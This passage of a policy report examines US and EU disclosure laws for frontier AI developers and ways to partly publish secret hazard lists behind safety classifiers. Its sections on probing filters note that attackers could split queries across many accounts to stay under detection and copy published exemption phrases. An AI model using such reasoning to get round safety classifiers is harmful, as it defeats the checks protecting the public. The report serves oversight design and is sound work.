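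The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duties. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including through expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It excludes information already available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Because each fact on a hazard list drawn from textbooks is public, a developer could argue that answers about it pose no catastrophic risk under the law, and leave the matching safeguards out of its framework. A regulator could reply with the compilation argument from US secrecy law, that a hundred scattered facts are not available in a form similar to one well-ordered answer. The regulator's reading seems closer to the purpose of the law, though the wording also permits the developer's.

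The disclosure duties concern catastrophic risk, so developers don't have to tell the public about the harmless questions they block. The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does touch on the problem, but only in a recital, which explains the code's aims without creating duties. In it, signatories recognise the value of methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A company is very unlikely to lose a case over that sentence, but a biologist whose questions were blocked could quote it in a complaint.

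New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* indicates, but some wording still differs. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" its safeguards, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's attorney general could use that wording to reject a framework that California's would accept. Illinois also copied the template and mainly added audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

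### SB 53's redaction clause

The redaction clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* permits redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep the removed information for five years. New York and Illinois adopted the clause almost word for word.

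"Necessary" is a fairly strict standard, and embarrassment isn't a ground for redaction. But a company can redact trade secrets even when publishing them wouldn't be dangerous. A company that spent months writing exceptions for teachers, collectors and shopkeepers into its banknote rules could call them a trade secret, although they would help a competitor far more than a forger. The harmless half of a constitution is therefore easy to withhold lawfully.

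The explanation's usefulness depends on how much detail the developer can give. Suppose a framework for banknotes has a blank page. One possible note reads "Appendix B withheld for public safety". Another explains that the company removed 40 entries naming papers and suppliers because forgers could use them as a shopping list, and that it left the headings in place. A retired fraud investigator could challenge the second note, for example by pointing out that any stationer's catalogue has the same information, but the first gives her nothing to challenge. The clause sets no minimum length or level of detail, and it lets a company say less where the description would itself reveal something sensitive. That exception is reasonable, but it gives a lazy or evasive company an excuse for the shorter note.

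A larger gap is that the redaction clause applies only when a developer redacts a document, while SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. A company that leaves the sensitive parts out of its summary has redacted nothing, so the clause doesn't require it to describe or justify the omission, or to keep the omitted information. The main protection against a selective summary is the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, but the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

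An unjustified redaction arguably counts as failing to publish a compliant document. Large developers face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in that class, and only the attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

The attorney general also has to find out about a violation. Nobody in the state government receives the unredacted framework, so officials know no more about what was removed than the public does. The likeliest informants are employees who assess catastrophic risks, because they may have seen both versions. SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law and report it to the attorney general or a federal authority. The five-year rule requires the company to have kept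 the evidence that would be needed to check such a report.

Freedom-of-information requests won't reveal much. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state, but it exempts those summaries from public-records requests. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions.

### Redactions in published documents

Anthropic's 2026 *Risk Report* has an appendix that is redacted except for its heading. It is uncertain whether SB 53's duty to explain redactions applies to the report. On its transparency page, updated in July 2026, Anthropic identifies the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 as its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the *Risk Report* is also voluntary, Anthropic may redact anything in it without giving a reason. If the company also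 relies on the report to meet SB 53's requirement for summaries, it must describe what kind of material the appendix held and explain why the public can't read it.

It is less clear how the law applies to nuclear results. The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, but its compliance framework also covers nuclear and radiological threats, so SB 53 may require a summary of how each new model did on nuclear risk. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives no results from NNSA's tests and explains that the agency limits what it shares. This resembles an explained redaction, though Anthropic can't disclose details it never received. It could presumably say more about the high-level metrics it received, if NNSA agreed.

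OpenAI's public summaries of its internal safeguards report and Anthropic's 2025 outline of its threat models use the other method, leaving out details without marking where. Both companies cite the risk of misuse as the reason, which amounts to SB 53's public-safety ground. But each explanation covers a whole document, so a reader can't tell whether a particular omission, such as the number of benign examples in OpenAI's test, is related to safety.

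### The European alternative

Under the EU code, signatories disclose more to the regulator than to the public. They give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI models, unredacted access to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Before they place a model on the market, they also submit a report on its risks, the measures taken against them and the reasons for going ahead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* explains. The public receives at most a summary of each document.

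California's rules let readers see where text was removed from a framework, but no independent party has to check what was removed. Under the European rules, a published summary may not show that anything was left out, but an official can compare it with the original. For a hazard list, the European method seems better in principle, because most readers couldn't judge a redaction note anyway. However, it depends on the AI Office having staff who can judge what was left out, and the office doesn't have to publish its conclusions.

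An unredacted framework may also contain less detail than the word "unredacted" suggests. The AI Office sees everything in the framework, but Samwald and colleagues require only a "high-level description" of the processes and measures, and they let the level of detail vary with the risk. A developer could submit a complete framework that never mentions a hazard list. However, signatories must develop risk scenarios and analyse each risk, which is a good part of what a threat model contains. They must also keep a changelog that explains every update to the framework and gives its version number and date.

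Signing the code is optional, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the AI Act. The Commission's powers come from the Act itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can request information, demand access to models or order a recall. If a submitted report had too little detail, the Commission could therefore ask for more, possibly including a classifier's written rules.

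### A classifier built from a restricted government list

A developer might train a nuclear classifier on a list from NNSA that it is not allowed to release. California law would require the developer's framework to describe its general approach to such safeguards, and its transparency report to summarise the nuclear risk assessment and the extent of outside involvement. If NNSA also evaluated the model, the report should normally mention that. Neither document has to include the list, so the developer can comply without redacting anything.

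If the developer quoted the list in its framework, it could redact the quotation. If the list falls under the statute on unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI), the easiest ground to defend would be compliance with federal law. For other controlled information, where the company may be bound only by an agreement, it could cite public safety or national security. SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

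The word "strictly" limits that exception. Explaining that a list exists and that the developer may not release it conflicts with a contract that forbids mentioning the list, but not with one that only forbids releasing it. If even mentioning the list is forbidden, the developer could lawfully publish a framework that never refers to the government's part, and the public could not know whose judgement the classifier follows. The developer still couldn't claim that its own experts had chosen the topics, because the contract does not require it to make a false statement.

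A European regulator would see what the developer wrote about the list, but the code doesn't ask developers to attach material like the list itself. If the Commission requested it, the developer might have to choose between European and American obligations. The code preserves confidentiality duties to the extent that EU law requires, and an American marking creates no duty under EU law. The AI Act's own confidentiality rules would protect the list once the Commission received it, but the developer would still have passed restricted information to a foreign authority. Asking NNSA first would be sensible. If the list is UCNI, the AI Office could also apply for access.

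A private auditor would have a better claim under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which entitles her to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. But the developer could argue that she doesn't need the list, because her job is to check whether the company does what its framework promises. If the company promises only to run and test a nuclear classifier, she can confirm that from logs and test results.

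Even if the auditor did need the list, a state law cannot override federal limits on who may read it. Illinois lets developers protect sensitive material by making auditors read it on the premises or by forbidding notes and copies, but these measures don't give her federal permission to read the list. If the list is UCNI, NNSA could solve this by signing an agreement with the audit firm, as it can with a developer, but none of the state laws can make it do so.

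### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to show that the processes work. Audits are attractive for secret risk models because a trustworthy auditor can read what the public can't.

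The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which is the usual weakness of private audits. Illinois tries to limit this conflict of interest. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

The auditor also checks redactions, although the act never says so directly. She audits compliance with the whole section on frameworks, which contains the redaction clause, and she has a right to the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. If the developer blacked out a page to hide weak testing, she can see that and has to report any material breach. The developer may then redact her report before anyone else reads it. It would need a lawful ground, which next year's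 auditor could check, but a developer that had already made an improper redaction might make another.

State officials also get the redacted report. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The attorney general could presumably demand the unredacted report in a lawsuit.

In an audit of this kind, an auditor who compared system logs with the framework would have had a good chance of noticing that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors for eleven months. Incident reporting probably would not have revealed it, because the state laws define a critical safety incident by actual harm or by a model that deceives its developer, and a disabled filter involves neither. An auditor is much less likely to notice that a hazard list omits an important topic. The act requires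 expertise in the safety of frontier models, which a firm can have without employing a virologist or a weapons physicist. A developer is also still in compliance if it applies a bad list exactly as its framework promises.

The act does require the audit report to describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. Unless the developer redacts that part, outsiders will learn whether the auditor saw the classifier's rules and hazard list or only a description of them.

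Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) scored California's SB 53 as it stood in August 2025 and counted mandatory independent audits among the bill's strengths, but the version enacted a month later doesn't require them. California's 2026 registry of auditors may make it easier for developers to find an auditor, but SB 53 doesn't require them to hire one. They only have to describe how they approach the use of outside assessors.

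In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could watch the rules change from week to week, while a yearly auditor sees mostly finished documents. They could also read redaction notes before publication and object to them. But companies can withdraw these voluntary promises, and the Illinois rules on payment and financial interests protect evaluators only if their work also counts as the statutory audit.

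Like the auditor, she would need authorisation to read a restricted government list, and working in the developer's office doesn't give her that. She could read the company's own rules without it, but much depends on what her contract lets her publish. If she could state each year that she had read the hazard list and found every redaction note accurate, the public would have an independent check well before the first Illinois audit.

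## How a controlled hazard list could be partly published

No disclosure law yet requires agencies or companies to publish the hazard lists they write, so they decide what outsiders may see. They could release some parts of a list and withhold the rest, because the arguments for and against publication apply much more strongly to some parts than to others. Most of the debate, however, is about whether to publish such a list at all.

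### What an attacker would learn

Supporters of secrecy make two claims: a list would guide attackers to what matters, and its omissions would show them what the filter misses.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) offers useful terms for the claim about guidance by describing several ways true information can enable harm. A data hazard is specific information, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable person can develop without further detail. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that anyone can look up, because an attacker has to search among countless possible methods and any hint shortens the search.

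A hazard list is mainly an attention hazard, and the more it narrows the search, the more serious the hazard. Suppose a would-be forger could read up on 400 subjects, and a central bank's list names 40 of them. With the list, he could skip nine-tenths of the reading. If it also marked the one entry that stops most amateurs, he could skip nearly all of it. If the list gave only five headings, such as "materials" and "printing", he could skip almost nothing, because he could have guessed them.

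The claim about omissions concerns a different kind of attacker. A novice who doesn't know that a certain coating matters won't notice that the list leaves it out. An experienced forger would notice, but he has little need of guidance. The guidance a list gives is therefore the main worry if the safeguards target people with basic training, as Anthropic's did in 2025, while the gaps it reveals are the main worry if they target sophisticated actors, as with Fable 5.

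Secrecy can also create an attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who sees somebody hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. A published list with one blacked-out heading would have this effect. The list's owner reveals less by withholding the same level of detail throughout.

### What secrecy costs

Supporters of openness reply that errors in a secret list go uncorrected, that users can't contest a rule they can't read, and that users can already infer part of what a deployed classifier blocks from its responses.

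Schneier on Security's *The Non-Security of Secrecy* concedes that secrecy keeps information from terrorists, especially the less capable ones, but argues that it doesn't improve security because it also prevents the public from evaluating countermeasures. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) argues that revealing a weakness can be a net benefit when the target would otherwise stay poorly defended. It cites government auditors' published reports on weak defences at US commercial nuclear power plants. Attackers presumably learned something from the reports, but the reports also played a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. By the same reasoning, outside readers who can spot errors matter most for a list that nobody maintains, which NNSA's could become if the agency has stopped working with Anthropic.

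Peter Swire, a law professor, proposed a way to weigh such effects in 2004. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it as a matrix of how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The four names below are Swire's, and the banknote examples are added.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the fact that forgers need paper | Open source: examples of harmless questions that a filter blocks |
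| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the exact indicators and the threshold | Information sharing: the rule text, and the topics that the filter often misses |

In Swire's model, secrecy is better when defenders can identify one another and a hierarchy can put better defences in place, as in an army. Disclosure is better when there are many defenders whom nobody can reach privately, such as the users of a popular program. An agency that gives its list to one developer is in the first situation. Small developers who train their own classifiers and have no contact with the agency are closer to the second, and they lose the most when the list stays secret.

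The model also helps with the argument that classifiers reveal their own boundaries. Secrecy works well against a first attack but poorly when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and learn from each attempt. CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity*, a response to Swire from Princeton, argues that secrecy does little when probing is easy and makes more sense when probing is difficult, impossible or pointless. A filter that visibly blocks questions is easy to probe, since every block or answer shows which side of the boundary the question falls on.

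But probing gives an attacker less than the list would, because he can test only questions he has already thought of, and his attempts leave a record. A forger who tried all 400 subjects on a chatbot would trigger the filter about 40 times and probably lose his account, whereas he could read a published list anonymously. Forty forgers who asked ten questions each and pooled the answers, however, would trigger the filter only about once per account. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft of the argument, already included communication among attackers as a factor.

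A classifier that flags conversations silently reveals much less to attackers than one that visibly blocks them. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains that Swire uses a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and that secrecy helps a defender a great deal in surveillance. Anthropic describes its nuclear classifier as a monitor and doesn't mention a visible block, so L may be close to zero for that classifier. The argument that attackers can find the boundary by testing it therefore supports publishing roughly where a visible filter draws the line, but it hardly applies to a silent one. Unfortunately, people whom a silent monitor wrongly flags also have the least chance to object.

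### Why a hazard list is not like a cipher

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers often cite this principle in response to arguments for secrecy. By that standard, a filter that protects people only while its list stays secret is badly designed.

The principle works for ciphers because a key is a random string that reveals nothing about the world. If it leaks, its owner can replace it within minutes, and the old key won't decrypt new messages. A stolen hazard list remains a guide to its subject even after it has been retired. A central bank could make such a guide obsolete only by redesigning its banknotes, and a nuclear agency has no equivalent option because the underlying physics doesn't change.

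Other parts of a risk model resemble cryptographic keys. A developer can change a threshold or replace a set of benign test questions in a day, and the old ones are then of little use to anyone. Kerckhoffs's principle supports publishing how a classifier works and who checks it, while keeping thresholds and current test questions secret and changing them often. The principle does not settle whether to publish the hazard list itself, because the list is neither a method nor a replaceable key.

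### Seven layers for a list of 40 indicators

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" for the evidence behind claims in AI safety research. This is the closest published scheme to one for hazard lists. Its levels are full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted third parties, and delayed release, in which researchers announce a restriction and publish the material once the risk has fallen.

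*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar ideas from a workshop of 22 experts on estimating catastrophic risks. Participants supported sharing general insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on each recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. They also suggested that a risk model's structure may often be more useful to share than its raw numbers, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

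Neither work covers lists of hazardous topics. The seven-layer scheme below is the author's own combination of these proposals and practices from the earlier cases. In the invented example used here, a central bank has written a list of 40 indicators of banknote counterfeiting, a regulation restricts the list's release, and an AI developer has trained a classifier on the list.

| Layer | What readers get | Gain | Risk | Precedent |
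|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence, author and legal basis | A notice that the central bank wrote a 40-entry list, and the regulation that restricts it | People know whose judgement the classifier follows and where to send a request | Confirms that officials worry about the subject | Anthropic named NNSA as the author, but not the legal basis |
| 2. Scope and headings | Machine checks, materials, passing notes, printing, security features | Experts can notice a missing subject | Points forgers to broad areas | The published themes in BioTIER |
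| 3. Examples of what is always allowed | "How can a shopkeeper check a note?" | Users know what should get through | Forgers learn how to sound innocent | The benign subjects named for NNSA's list |
| 4. Error rates by heading | False flags under each heading, and one detection rate for the whole list | Shows which honest users bear the false alarms | A weak heading invites attacks | Anthropic's test figures, for the nuclear classifier as a whole |
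| 5. Dated log of changes | "June: materials narrowed after complaints from bookbinders" | Users can tell a changed rule from a malfunction | The timing may reveal a new concern | The changelog that the EU code requires for safety frameworks |
| 6. Rule text, for vetted reviewers | The full rules and borderline cases, under a confidentiality agreement | Somebody independent can judge where the line runs | Leaks | OpenAI's disclosure of its policy text to the UK AI Security Institute |
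| 7. Indicators, for cleared or contracted staff | All 40 entries | The developer can build and test the classifier | Nobody else can see the mistakes | NNSA's list at Anthropic |

The risk from the headings depends partly on how the bank presents them. It should print them in alphabetical order, without the number of entries under each. If readers learned that 15 of the 40 entries concerned security features, they would know where the bank saw the most danger. The bank should also list topics without linking them to weaknesses. BioTIER, by Marshall and colleagues, prints every theme but does not say which one nearly all the models failed on.

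The published examples of allowed requests should be harmless no matter who asks. Central banks print their advice for shopkeepers on leaflets, so a forger gains nothing from learning that the filter allows it. An exception for film props depends on a claim that any forger can copy, so its wording should appear only in the rule text for reviewers. A verified exemption would serve prop makers better than a published phrase, which would soon stop working because everybody would use it.

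The bank would need to divide error rates in a similar way. A forger would learn very little from false-flag rates by heading, but he could learn where to try from a detection rate of 60% under "machine checks". The bank could publish one detection rate for the whole list and give the breakdown only to reviewers until the developer has fixed the weak headings.

Compulsory publication may also lead developers to measure less. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that pressure to disclose internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, for fear of finding something unfavourable. If developers announced a schedule of tests in advance, outsiders could at least notice a missing result. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suggested legal protection for anyone who discloses a risk before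 a fix exists, which would address the same fear.

The log usually needs only a heading, a direction (wider or narrower) and a short reason for each change. If the bank publishes changes in monthly batches, readers can't easily connect one with a particular arrest. The reasons would be easier to write if the bank also kept a private record of its assumptions, as the workshop participants recommended for risk models. The record would include the evidence for each assumption and the bank's confidence in it. When home printers improve, staff could use it to find the entries that assumed poor printers.

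The two restricted layers depend on who reads them. The workshop participants thought an organisation that provides services to a developer shouldn't later audit that developer. NNSA supplied the nuclear indicators and validated the classifier, so by that standard someone else should review the indicators. A weapons laboratory that had no part in writing the list could do this without the list being shown to anyone who lacks a clearance.

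### Tearline versions

Intelligence agencies already produce less restricted versions of secret documents by writing tearlines. A tearline is a portion of a report that gives its substance without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. The name comes from tearing off the part of the page that other people may read. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires tearlines for most reports that contain threat information and whose originator controls further distribution.

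The central bank could write a tearline for every entry. If an entry lists three papers and their suppliers and records that cashiers in secret tests most often accepted the second paper, its tearline might read, "Requests to obtain paper that imitates banknote paper." Reviewers could read the tearline under their agreement, and the public headings would summarise it further.

Three features of the directive would transfer well:

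- A tearline must be consistent with the facts and judgements in the original. The bank could make an entry vaguer, but it couldn't add false entries to mislead forgers.
- Agencies must write for the broadest possible readership, and recipients may propose wording that suits their needs. A teachers' association could ask for a version that makes clear whether lessons on printing are safe.
- Agencies must tell recipients promptly when their view of a source's credibility changes. For a hazard list, the equivalent is a correction whenever the evidence behind an entry weakens.

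An intelligence report is often secret because of how the agency learned something, so the agency can remove the source and release the finding. But a finding in a hazard list may itself be dangerous, so tearlines suit headings, reasons for changes and a general threat model better than the most detailed indicators.

NNSA has in effect already done this once, when it prepared indicators that it could share with Anthropic. A public version would require similar work again. Writing the controlled and public versions at the same time takes less work, because the writers still remember why each detail is sensitive.

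Outsiders can't check that a tearline matches its original, because they see only the tearline. A reviewer with access to both would have to sign a statement that the two match.

### Proving which list was in force

Suppose a bookbinder complains that the filter blocked her in May, and the bank replies that it had narrowed the entry on paper in April. She cannot tell whether the bank changed the entry in April or after her complaint. Cryptographers would solve this with a commitment, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes as a way to commit to a message, such as a statement or a dataset, without revealing it.

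The simplest commitment uses a hash, the kind of one-way function that SecureDNA applies to DNA sequences:

1. The bank joins the full text of the list to a long random number.
2. It computes the hash of the two together, which is a string of fixed length.
3. It publishes the hash with a date and a version number, and keeps the text and the random number.
4. In a dispute, it shows both to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

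According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on certifying secret AI models, a commitment must be hiding, so that the published string reveals nothing about the message, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly open the same string to two different messages. If the bank had changed even a comma after May, the auditor's hash would not match.

The random number makes the commitment hiding. Suppose a forger has a leaked copy of an old version and knows that the new one adds a single entry. Without the random number, he could list a thousand plausible additions, hash each resulting list in well under a second, and see whether any hash matches the commitment. He would otherwise have to guess the random number as well, which is infeasible if the number is long enough.

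The bank could also publish a separate hash for each heading, each computed with its own random number. It could then show a court the entries on materials and prove that they were in force without revealing the rest of the list.

A hash proves which text existed on a given date, but it doesn't show whether the list is any good. It also doesn't show that the developer used the list. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* illustrates this second problem with an insurer that passes an audit with one model and could then serve customers with another. The standard remedy is to add a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. This is a mathematical proof that the answer came from the committed model, and it reveals nothing else about the model.

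*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) goes further, with a system in which a developer publishes commitments to its training data and its model's weights, along with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. The developer can then answer an auditor's question about the data and prove that it computed the answer correctly. The central bank's developer could prove in this way that every training example about watermarks carried a certain label, but not that the label was sensible. Such proofs also take far more computing than a hash, so dated records with version numbers, like SecureDNA's receipts, are probably a better start.

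### Testing quality with a sample

An auditor doesn't need to see the list to measure how often the classifier wrongly flags honest users. She collects 300 questions about banknotes from teachers, collectors, shopkeepers and bookbinders. People independent of both the bank and the developer confirm that the questions are harmless. She then submits them through ordinary accounts, so that the developer can't recognise them, and counts how many are flagged.

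If the classifier flags 6 of the 300 questions, the measured false-positive rate is 2%. Another 300 questions of the same kind might produce four flags or nine, so the auditor should also report a 95% interval, here about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.7%, only about one audit in 40 would produce six or more flags, and if it were 4.3%, six or fewer would be equally rare. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the interval's width, so 24 flags in 1,200 questions would give an interval of about 1.3% to 3.0%.

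Errors can be concentrated under one heading even when the average error rate is low. If the auditor asked 60 questions under each of the five headings and all six flags came under "materials", the flag rate would be 2% overall but 10% for that heading.

| Heading | Questions | Flags | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 60 | 6 | 10% | about 3.8% to 20.5% |
| Each of the other four | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0% to about 6% |
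| All five together | 300 | 6 | 2% | about 0.7% to 4.3% |

Bookbinders would be right to complain about the filter even if the bank truthfully described it as 98% accurate on harmless questions overall. Confidence intervals for single headings are wide, so a bank that promises error rates by heading needs several hundred questions for each. Harmless questions are easy to collect, and the bank can publish old ones when the auditor replaces them.

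These intervals account only for chance, not for test questions that differ from what people really ask. Anthropic's synthetic prompts had that problem when the Middle East was in the news. An auditor who draws questions from real logs avoids it, but has to trust the logs. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a remedy in another setting. Customers send the auditor a commitment to each of their queries, so the company can't alter its records before the audit.

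The bank's developer should also commit to the list and the classifier before the auditor chooses her questions. In the certification process that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* illustrates, the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so it could adjust the model to do well on that data.

None of this would detect a topic that the list leaves out. One possible test, also devised for this report, is to ask retired fraud investigators who have never seen the bank's list to write 25 indicators. A reviewer with access to the list then counts how many it already covers. If it covers 20, the estimated coverage is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 93%. Only the percentage would be made public, and the bank could consider adding the five missing indicators. The estimate will be too high if the investigators were trained by the same people as the bank's staff, because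 both groups would then overlook the same things. In a weapons field, the outside experts' 25 entries would themselves be a hazard list, so the experts would have to write them under the same restrictions as the original list.

### Appeals and review dates

Blocked users who want someone to look at their question need a different complaint route from critics of the list who want a restriction reconsidered.

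When a blocked user appeals, a reviewer who knows the rule text could decide that the classifier misread the rule, that it applied the rule correctly, or that the rule is too broad and should go back to the bank. The developer could publish the number of decisions of each kind without describing any question. A forger might appeal repeatedly to learn exactly what the rule covers, so the reviewer should ask for proof of identity and disclose only the decision and the rule's broad heading.

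The tearline directive and Navaie's proposal offer models for challenging a restriction. ODNI gives agencies seven days to answer a routine request for a tearline and at most 24 hours for an urgent one. An agency that refuses must justify its decision, and the requester can appeal to the head of the agency that wrote the report. The directive does not give the public these rights, but the central bank could adopt the same steps for outside requests.

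Navaie would have a committee complete and sign a form for every restriction. The form covers five points:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale,
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it could cause,
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger,
- which level of disclosure applies,
- a date or condition for looking at the restriction again.

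If any of the five is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction. When the committee withholds material, a public log records what kind it was, when the committee will reconsider and who signed the decision. If the decision is challenged, a second committee reviews it, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision.

This would suit a hazard list well, except perhaps for the signatures. Navaie wants named individuals so that somebody is answerable for each decision. But in weapons fields, a public list of people who have read the indicators would interest foreign intelligence services. Bostrom calls the danger of being targeted for what one knows a "knowing-too-much hazard". The log could instead give the signatories' institutions and roles, with their names available to an auditor.

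Review dates counter a tendency for restrictions to spread. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 homeland security officials from US federal, state and local government and from industry, and 67% said that the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had increased since 2000. Only five said that it had decreased. Officials risk blame for releasing too much but are rarely criticized for releasing too little.

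The workshop participants wanted risk models to be updated when the evidence changes, such as when a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack appears, because a fixed calendar alone leads to too few updates in fast periods and wasted work in slow ones. The bank should review restrictions both when the evidence changes and once a year, because evidence that an entry has become harmless might otherwise go unnoticed.

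The bank also has to decide what happens if the date passes without a review. Automatic release would put pressure on officials, but nobody can take back a published indicator. For detailed entries, a public notice that the review is overdue would be safer, and it would give critics a specific delay to object to. Automatic release makes more sense for low-risk material such as old benign test questions.

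### Headings that guide and releases that only reassure

Publishing even five headings might help someone cause harm. This is a minor concern for banknotes or long-established weapons, where the headings would resemble a textbook's table of contents. It is serious for a new threat that only a few specialists have noticed, because the heading alone may be an idea hazard. BioTIER's published themes are only a partial precedent, since readers learn more from a government's heading than from the same words published by a nonprofit.

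A workable rule would be to publish a heading only if an official public document, such as an export control list, already treats the subject as dangerous. Readers would then learn almost nothing new from seeing it listed. The bank could place other subjects under a broader heading, so that "a new method of copying holograms" becomes part of "security features". Experts could not then check whether the list covers that method; only the reviewers could. The bank should also release the layers one at a time, starting with the least sensitive, because it can always publish more later.

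Partial release may also reassure people without informing them. A bank that publishes five headings, a hash and a 2% false-positive rate looks open, but its list might omit the subject that matters most. Anthropic's figure of zero false positives was similarly reassuring, but it was based on only about 80 benign prompts. Owners can also choose to publish the layers that make them look good. Navaie warns that any compliance regime can become an empty routine, and proposes unannounced spot audits and a lottery that selects claims for independent verification.

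Independent checks are unlikely to happen unless someone arranges them. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an outside replication, audit or attack test of its main claim. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and only one person coded it, but even the upper end of the 95% interval, 27.8%, would make such checks uncommon.

Readers can judge a partial release by whether it could have shown that the owner was wrong. A false-positive rate from an independent sample could have done so, as could a reviewer's opinion that the bank had no power to edit. A hash could reveal that a list was backdated, but not that its contents were flawed. The bank should therefore state beside each figure what nobody has tested. If no outsider has checked whether the 40 indicators are complete, the bank should say so directly under the headings, where a journalist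 copying the list of subjects will see it.
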